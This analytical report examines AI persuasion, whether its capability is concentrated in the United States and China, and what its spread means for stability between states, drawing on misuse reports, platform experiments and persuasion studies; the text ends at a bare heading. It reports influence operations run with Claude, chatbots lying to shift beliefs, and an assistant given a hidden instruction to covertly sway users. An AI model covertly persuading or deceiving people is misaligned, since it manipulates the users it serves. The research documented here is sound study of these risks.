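# The Spread of AI Persuasion Capability Beyond the United States and China, and Its Effect on World Stability

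## What is AI persuasion, and what would its spread mean?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, intend or do, by honest or dishonest means. The system may be a chatbot that argues with one person at a time, or software that writes thousands of posts. Governments, campaigns, advertisers and private firms can all use it. The most capable models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Whether the capability spreads beyond those two countries, and how that would affect relations between states, depends a good deal on what the capability consists of.

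### Persuasion and the things people confuse with it

This report defines persuasion broadly because, in international politics, the same model can be used for both honest and dishonest influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the word for any influence that aims to change beliefs or behaviour. This includes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh, and manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. They define deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately plants false beliefs. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, instead treats deception as separate from persuasion. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note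 that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) does not require intent in its definition of persuasion. It gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although nobody at Google had meant the chatbot to convince him. Deliberate use matters more for relations between states.

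Unlike persuasion, coercion uses threats or penalties to change what each option is worth to the target, without changing the target's view of the facts. A government coerces a newspaper editor if it threatens him with prison, and persuades his readers if it convinces them that he takes bribes. *Inter-Agent Influence* points out that the two combine easily, because a threat may work better when it comes with a justification that helps the target give in.

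Surveillance can succeed without changing anyone's mind. In Mali, a consultant for the national security authorities used Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, to build a system that gathers data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on individuals, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). A propagandist could later use such dossiers to decide whom to approach and with what message, but someone would still have to deliver the message.

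People most often confuse AI persuasion with producing false content, but a persuasive message may be entirely accurate. False content may also persuade nobody. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a good example of this among several influence operations, which are organised efforts to shape opinion or decisions in a target population, usually while hiding who is behind them. In one, a French advertising agency named LKM Company used Claude to fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

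Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. How often Google's Gemini 3 Pro model used manipulative tactics in conversation did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So the volume of material, the size of the audience and the change in what people think or do are separate quantities, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

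### The technology in plain terms

A large language model is a program that has learned to handle language from a huge amount of text. It consists of layers of connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In the first stage of training, the program predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

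In post-training, the next stage, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs they prefer. This takes much less computing power than the first stage but a great deal of human labour. Developers can also deliberately make a model more persuasive at this stage. One method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score possible replies by how far each will probably shift a person's opinion.

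Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, train it further and remove its safeguards. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut a customer off.

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps with little human prompting. An agent given a target might look up the person's interests, draft a message, send it and answer the reply. It can therefore do some of the work of the office that employs a writer, as well as the writing that a chatbot can do. As a result, it is becoming harder to separate the role of the technology from that of the people who use it.

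### Four components

An organisation that wants to change opinion in a foreign country needs data about the audience, channels to reach people, and staff to plan and run the campaign, as well as a model that argues well.

Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model from the American company OpenAI, talked with people who believed conspiracy theories. One participant argued that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. GPT-4 agreed about the melting point but explained that steel can fail without melting, since it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. Across 2,190 participants, three rounds of such conversation reduced belief by an average of 16.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still there two months later.

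Audience data lets a sender personalise a message, or fit it to what they know about the recipient. According to Anthropic, the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The company fed it census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records, and used them to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies around disputes over race, religion and royalty.

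The same platform shows that data can achieve little without a channel for reaching people. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, but Anthropic found no sign that their posts had spread into real communities. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far an influence operation travels beyond its own accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with a simpler arrangement, in which Claude wrote scripts and a local FM station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast them every day. Bengio and colleagues also observe that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it.

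Staff choose the aims, know the country and keep the work going, and AI has started to substitute for them. Operators at three Iranian state-aligned institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals, systems of invented personas and target lists. Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, score staff articles and advise on whom to dismiss. These cases come from a single company that sees only the use of its own models, so they are better for illustrating the components than for estimating how common each one is.

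The four may spread at different speeds. A model is a file, so copying it takes as long as downloading it. Data describes particular people at a particular time, so records of French voters are no help in Malaysia. Its owners usually guard it, but thieves can take it quickly. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, for example, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body. Fake accounts take weeks to set up, but building an audience that listens takes years. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station Radio Lengo Songo back in 2017. Skilled staff can change employers, cross borders or work for an influence contractor, a private firm that runs influence operations for clients.

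In 2023, *Artificial Influence* listed expertise, money, data and regulation as the factors that would decide who gains persuasive power from AI. It added that money alone might be enough if someone sold persuasion as a service. LKM Company and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri both offered something close to that, though neither could show that it had won over a real public. Saying that a government has "the capability" can therefore hide that it has an excellent model but no audience, or a television network but only a mediocre model.

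### What proliferation means for software

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more states, companies and groups. The term is most associated with nuclear weapons, and the comparison with AI persuasion is useful mainly for where it fails. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a strong international regime with confining the bomb to nine states. The regime can track physical materials, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either one produces detectable emissions or requires large plants. Herzog explains that monitors have long concentrated on these materials because the later step of turning them into a weapon can take place in a small laboratory.

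The spread of software is harder to control, because copying a model leaves the original in place and requires no ore, reactors or shipments. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the weights are not available, a rival can still try to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Many users will rent access to a model instead of owning one, as the Istanbul company did with Claude. Anthropic was able to ban that company, but no supplier could have cut off a customer who had downloaded an open-weight model.

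*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has fairly clear lines between peaceful and military use, such as the enrichment of uranium to bomb grade, while AI has none. A system that helps a business write mass emails can write disinformation just as well. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes much the same objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology with a low barrier to entry. Persuasion is an especially hard case because salesmen, teachers and doctors all persuade people as part of their work, and a model that could not make a convincing argument would be of little use to them.

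The one physical input is the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large models. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for building AI models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for non-proliferation on this basis. It proposes that states track AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and build safeguards into the models. These measures could plausibly slow a newcomer who wants to train the next frontier model. They would not affect models that people have already downloaded, so their value against AI persuasion depends on whether persuasion needs the newest models.

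Scarcity only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that there are only nine nuclear-armed states chiefly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Governments could in principle decline AI persuasion too, but they have much less reason to. Trying to build a bomb was expensive and invited outside pressure, while a government can rent a chatbot and hire a contractor for little money and deny any involvement.

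### Where the question came from

People were asking about AI persuasion before the technology was very good. In 2020, when the language model GPT-3 was new, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined several tools in his essay *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk). They included analysers that test propaganda on audiences and refine it, chatbots retrained to argue for a chosen conclusion, and a "coach" that reads a conversation and suggests what a person should say next. He labelled the essay speculation and expected gradual progress, with defences also improving. But he thought the tools would be unevenly distributed, and that even a modest decline in how well societies reason could add to the risk of world war, revolution and sectarian conflict.

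A year later, Beth Barnes took up the subject in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began by arguing that persuasion is hard. Brief messages from strangers rarely change anything important, and people are unlikely to have evolved to be so easily led. Friends and spouses probably have much more influence, but a campaign cannot give every voter that kind of personal attention. AI might make it possible. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations for a system to learn from. She gave a 30 per cent chance that an AI companion would have roughly as much influence on people's opinions as a partner does, well before AI was capable of long-range strategy, but called her numbers "very made-up". Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps had drawn tens of millions of users by early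 2026, though this does not show that the apps influence people as much as a spouse does.

*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that a few American and Chinese organisations already had great power to manipulate people, built on records of human behaviour. It added that "anyone with enough data can do it". If that is right, the two countries could not expect to keep that power to themselves for long.

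### What stability means

World stability is a loose term, used here to mean fewer wars and crises between states, governments that outsiders do not topple, and agreements that hold.

AI persuasion can affect world stability. The websites of LKM Company, an advertising agency in France, carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and on its dangerous tensions with neighbouring Rwanda. Anthropic could not establish who had paid for the articles and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. The articles reached few people, which is a reason to doubt that they made conflict more likely, but a better-connected contractor could take on the same work.

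Here, a government is toppled from outside only if a foreign power tips an election, or helps bring a crowd onto the streets, while posing as a local voice. Voters throwing out their own government doesn't count as instability, however bitter the campaign. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write news copy, amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. In most real cases, it will be hard to tell whether propaganda changed the result, because nobody can rerun the election without it. Stability in this sense is also different from good government, since a ruler who uses AI to persuade his own citizens to accept repression may make the country more stable but worse to live in.

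Agreements between states could limit AI persuasion, but its spread could also undermine them. Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and Klyman and Piliero propose a similar joint statement that would limit the use of AI in influence operations. Each side has reason to keep such a promise only while it can tell whether the other is keeping it. That requires attribution, or working out who is behind an operation, which gets harder with each contractor between a government and the content it pays for.

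## Have the United States and China ever had this capability to themselves?

Asking how AI persuasion will spread assumes that a few powers have it now and the rest do not. The fullest case for that assumption is the 2023 LessWrong post *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, by the pseudonymous "trevor". His main concern is the software that decides what people see on social media, more than chatbots that argue, and he thinks American and Chinese organisations had already learned to steer people with it. Some steps in his argument have evidence behind them, and others are guesses.

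### The argument of 2023

trevor's argument starts with the data that social media companies collect. The companies watch billions of people in a setting they control, and record what each person looks at and how quickly they scroll past it. A pause of a few milliseconds over one topic means nothing by itself, but trevor argues that with enough users, such details reveal how different kinds of people react to different ideas. Nobody disputes that platforms keep detailed records of behaviour, but the claim that these records show how to change someone's mind is conjecture. It is surely easier to predict what a person will click on than what would make them vote differently.

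A platform could also automate experiments with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries several options, tracks the results and shifts towards whatever works. The platform could test combinations of posts on its users and keep those that move people in a chosen direction, even if no employee understood why they worked. Platforms do run experiments on their users, and Facebook has published some. However, trevor accepts that the method works only for results that someone can measure. A company can easily measure time spent in an app, but it would find it much harder to measure a change in what someone thinks about Taiwan.

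According to trevor, if American companies held back from manipulation while Chinese ones did not, American intelligence agencies would worry about falling behind and would press the companies to act. He adds that the agencies often lack the skill to build such systems but can hire people from Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. The incentive is believable, but he gives no example of anyone taking a working persuasion system from a company to an agency.

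The last step in trevor's argument is that the leaders would keep rivals out, for example by data poisoning, which means slipping false records into a rival's data so that any system trained on it learns the wrong lessons. He gives no example of this either. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his remark that anyone with enough data can gain the same capability, because another country could then end the lead by stealing data, buying it or launching a popular app. In the comments he says that Russia has the technology too, so by his own account the United States and China did not have it to themselves in 2023.

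His boldest claim is that the effectiveness of psychological research and manipulation grows tenfold every four years. He doesn't say what he is measuring or give any measurements. When a commenter doubted that the rate could last, he replied that growth in computing power could supply much of the increase. But computing power is an input, and there's no reason to expect persuasion to grow in proportion to it, just as an advertiser who doubles the budget can't expect to double sales.

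### What the commenters doubted

One commenter thought trevor was overcomplicating things, because the methods Mussolini used to win a mass following through the media a century ago still work, and people, unlike software, cannot be patched against them. A chatbot could make each person feel listened to, draw them into a group, and then persuade them with simple language and constant repetition, as demagogues do. If this is right, the United States and China have even less of a monopoly than trevor's remark about data implies, since the methods are publicly known and need no secret database. In reply, trevor said AI would find new methods that its targets could not recognise. The only technique he names, the "clown attack", makes an idea embarrassing by having ridiculous people voice it, and another commenter pointed out that this is also old.

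In the longest objection, the commenter asked why American agencies, if they could steer opinion, had not stopped political movements that damaged American institutions. The commenter added that nobody had changed whether people in Taiwan thought of themselves as Chinese, although the island's future may depend on it, and that China had not even made its own citizens less pessimistic. The files that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013 mostly described collecting everything and searching it for particular people, and showed little sign of an effort to shape culture.

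In reply, trevor fairly pointed out that Snowden's leak came when modern machine learning was new. He also said that the great powers use these tools mainly for defence, and that platforms end up showing people clumsy attempts at influence because these make users feel safe and come back. This makes his theory very hard to test, because failed attempts can be counted as camouflage and successful ones are by definition unnoticed.

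### What Facebook's experiments found

Facebook's published experiments are the best evidence of a platform's ability to influence its own users. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of a message at the top of the news feed on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. The message encouraged people to vote, helped them find a polling place and had an "I Voted" button. About 60 million users saw the message with the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw it without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

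The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect of the faces could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 points.

The message's effect was tiny, but it added up across 60 million people. Bond and colleagues estimated that it brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. They point out that George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, which again found a significant rise in voting.

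These experiments measured whether people voted, and nobody tried to change whom they voted for. A platform could still tip a close election by showing such a message only to one party's likely supporters. The part of the message that worked was the friends' faces, and Facebook had an advantage over an outsider with a thousand fake accounts because it knew who everyone's friends were.

The experiment on mood found even less. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. When they hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had opposite effects of a similar size. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one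 person. The study measured mood by counting words, which are an imperfect guide to how people feel.

Facebook did not ask these users whether they wanted to take part. It relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent. The episode supports trevor's claim that platforms can experiment on people without their knowledge, but not his claim that platforms learn to control them.

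The voting result also makes his growth rate look doubtful. In the comments he says that there was not much capability in 2015, so the hundredfold increase would have come between then and 2023. Applied to an effect of 0.39 points, that increase would mean a single message raised turnout by 39 points, which people would have noticed. He could have meant something else by effectiveness, such as the cost of influencing each person, but he doesn't say so. Platforms may have run stronger experiments without publishing them, but outsiders can check only the published ones, which show great reach and small effects.

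### A covert American campaign

If the American government had superior persuasion technology, its military might be expected to use it against China. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes a military campaign that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos on social media and attacked the masks, test kits and vaccines that China was supplying. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X, then called Twitter. Other accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might forbid them.

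The military's methods were crude. X identified more than 150 accounts from their internet addresses and browser data. Facebook's staff easily spotted the military's fake accounts and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that the accounts broke Facebook's rules. A later Pentagon audit blamed the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. General Dynamics IT nevertheless won a $493 million contract in 2024 to continue providing covert influence services.

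The episode also doesn't fit trevor's picture of companies and agencies working together. Facebook did leave some accounts running after the military said it was using many of them for counterterrorism. But when the vaccine posts continued, Facebook's executives complained to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered the military to stop. At least six senior State Department officials had also objected. Although some of the world's most powerful platforms were American, the US military had to use fake accounts to run propaganda on them, much as a foreign government would.

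Nobody knows how well the campaign worked. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them. The low vaccination rate in the Philippines, where only 2.1 million of 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, is poor evidence that the campaign succeeded, because concerns about a dengue vaccine rolled out in 2016 had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines. The campaign could still have done serious harm, since people were dying of the disease and some may have believed the posts.

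### GoLaxy's plans and GoLaxy's record

The best evidence on the Chinese side comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells software for monitoring public opinion. In April 2025 a security researcher sent some of its internal files to Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon technology official at Vanderbilt University. An employee unhappy about pay and conditions appears to have leaked them. The Record reports that the files run to 399 pages and that Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson was very sceptical at first. Goldstein and Benson later released the files as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

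An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) expressed little doubt that GoLaxy was already running operations with humanlike bot networks and psychological profiles of its targets. The company's files describe a system called GoPro, short for Smart Propaganda System, that is meant to follow political debates, choose targets, write material tailored to them and answer opponents in real time. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures.

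Former American officials told The New York Times, however, that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. According to the files, it worked closer to home. During the pandemic it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently with little effect, and public opposition later forced the government to change that policy. In Hong Kong it identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the national security law of 2020. Before Taiwan's election of January 2024 it recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters. The party that Beijing opposed stayed in power but in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether the effort made any difference. It is unclear from the files whether GoPro ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically.

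Even this account depends largely on the company's own files, which may exaggerate its abilities to impress customers. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or working on elections, and calls itself an independent business. Former American officials say that spy agencies had confirmed its work for China's Ministry of State Security. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. It also quotes Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who thinks it is unclear whether AI makes influence operations more effective.

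*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund study of the Chinese industry, gives a more sober picture. Researchers have found that the accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company was short of money and had trouble creating convincing personas on Facebook. It gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. This makes the personas harder to detect, but the extra work per account uses up some of the savings expected from automation.

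Ohlberg also found that GoLaxy is one of many such firms. Since 2016 the central government has required public bodies at every level to respond quickly when criticism spreads online, so hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices all buy monitoring services. Many companies, large and small, compete for this business, and many also sell software for managing people who post comments on instruction. Even officials in minor cities now want suppliers who can cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. These methods were therefore widely available in China well before anyone asked whether they would spread abroad.

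### Which parts were ever concentrated

People trained to manipulate opinion online were common outside China too. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, their inventory for 2020, Samantha Bradshaw, Hannah Bailey and Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute found governments or political parties manipulating opinion on social media in 81 countries, up from 70 a year earlier. In 48 countries, private firms did this work for political clients. The researchers relied heavily on news reports, so some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention. The inventory also counts clumsy campaigns as well as skilled ones, and doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Even so, it makes it very unlikely that only the United States and China had the trained people.

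China may not even have ranked second. The New York Times reports that its foreign campaigns were long less aggressive and less effective than Russia's, and that American officials expect AI to help it make up for this. So skilled staff, one of the four components of the capability, were never concentrated in the United States and China.

American and Chinese companies build most of the best models, but many other people can use them. GoLaxy's public platform began using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so a competitor in another country could have downloaded much the same model.

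Data about behaviour has been concentrated, mostly in a few companies. Outside access to it seems uneven. GoLaxy, by its own figures, gathered four million posts from X but only 10,000 from Facebook. Posts also show only what people choose to publish, while platforms also record what people read, whom they talk to most and when they stop scrolling. Experiments have separately measured how much such private data adds to persuasion.

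Channels were the most concentrated of all, at least online. Facebook could put a message in front of 60 million Americans in one day, while the Pentagon's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. Facebook controlled that reach, and a government that wanted to use it had to persuade the company, force it or get around it.

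## How strongly can AI change what people think and do?

Facebook's election message reached 60 million people but changed the behaviour of very few of them. A chatbot that argues with one person at a time reaches fewer people but can influence each of them more. In recent experiments, a single conversation moved opinions by 10 points or more on a scale from 0 to 100, yet an AI assistant that subtly favoured one side for two months hardly changed them. Both findings are probably right, and which one applies depends on who is trying to persuade whom.

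Two measures of persuasion are easy to confuse, and neither counts votes. Some researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and report the average shift, compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade. A shift of 10 points on that scale may mean that everyone moved a little, so it can't be read as one person in ten changing sides. Other researchers report the share of people who say they support a policy, so a rise of 10 percentage points means ten more supporters in every hundred people.

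### Chatbots against campaign videos

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the leading models of 2025 with a human-made campaign message. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. One of their two questions was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants discussed the question by text with a chatbot from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, which argued in favour. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a human advocate made the case, and a comparison group watched a video unrelated to politics. The researchers scored each answer as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference.

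In the pooled results, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and the video used as the human condition raised it by 13.5. The video could not answer objections, while a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The benchmark therefore shows that chatbots were more persuasive than a short campaign advertisement among people paid to sit through either, but not how they compare with a person in conversation. Participants gave their answers straight afterwards, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

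The evidence on the other question, about the minimum wage, is weaker. The human video failed to display, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 percentage points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second round in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models, had no human comparison. Its chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, and the effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The companies have since released more capable models.

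The earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), tested older Claude models on more than 10,000 people and found no advantage for AI. In the first study, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements. Better models are the obvious explanation for the change by August 2025, but the newer chatbots also wrote roughly twice as much per conversation, which matters a great deal for persuasion.

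### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In June 2026 a British team set AI against people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the main experiments each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI came out ahead of every group of humans:

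| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

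The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and pace. Under those limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. So the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of argument it produces. The experiment may exaggerate that advantage because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, whereas someone working for a real influence operation could paste in prepared paragraphs.

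The claims did not have to be true to persuade. Participants could barely tell which partners had told them false things, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a study of 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing the chatbots to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracy, but an operator who wants to deceive people has no reason to give that instruction.

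Most of the effect disappeared within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

A government that wants to influence an election or draw crowds into the streets needs to change what people do, not just how they answer surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, published in April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign,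 or with one that discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

The June study also measured effects on donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising funds for it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus four and a half months later, having talked to the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on what they gave.

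The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first petition experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. With only 15 and eight cases to compare, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so they don't prove that the two effects are unrelated. They do mean that researchers can't infer a chatbot's effect on behaviour from its effect on opinions alone.

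The mismatch arose partly because the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but gained extra signatures mainly from people who already did. An operation trying to bring a crowd onto the streets may therefore only need to find and mobilise sympathisers, without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition is a very small act, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a protest where they might be arrested.

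### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had picked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead tested what happens when an assistant that people use for their own purposes covertly favours one side. They built a service resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 of them entered the experiment, which ran from 5 August to 28 September 2026.

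The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. They divided the participants at random into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
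- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, of the kind that earlier experiments had used.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and 2,566 people completed the final survey.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot. Hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is rough, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to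 a gain of 3.7.

The assistant rarely had a chance to persuade people about basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had done so. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60 per cent. Even then, basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

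Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Among people who had at least one conversation in which the hidden instruction led the assistant to argue its side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were probably too short to persuade people much. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot in the open one. That fits the British team's result when it limited the AI to the debaters' pace.

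Users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the service biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment.

Stronger attempts at persuasion are possible, since Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and further training can make a model more persuasive. Participants also knew when they joined the study that they might see persuasive material, which may have put some of them on guard. On the other hand, the researchers picked an easy issue, and people would presumably be harder to persuade on abortion or immigration. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

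### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

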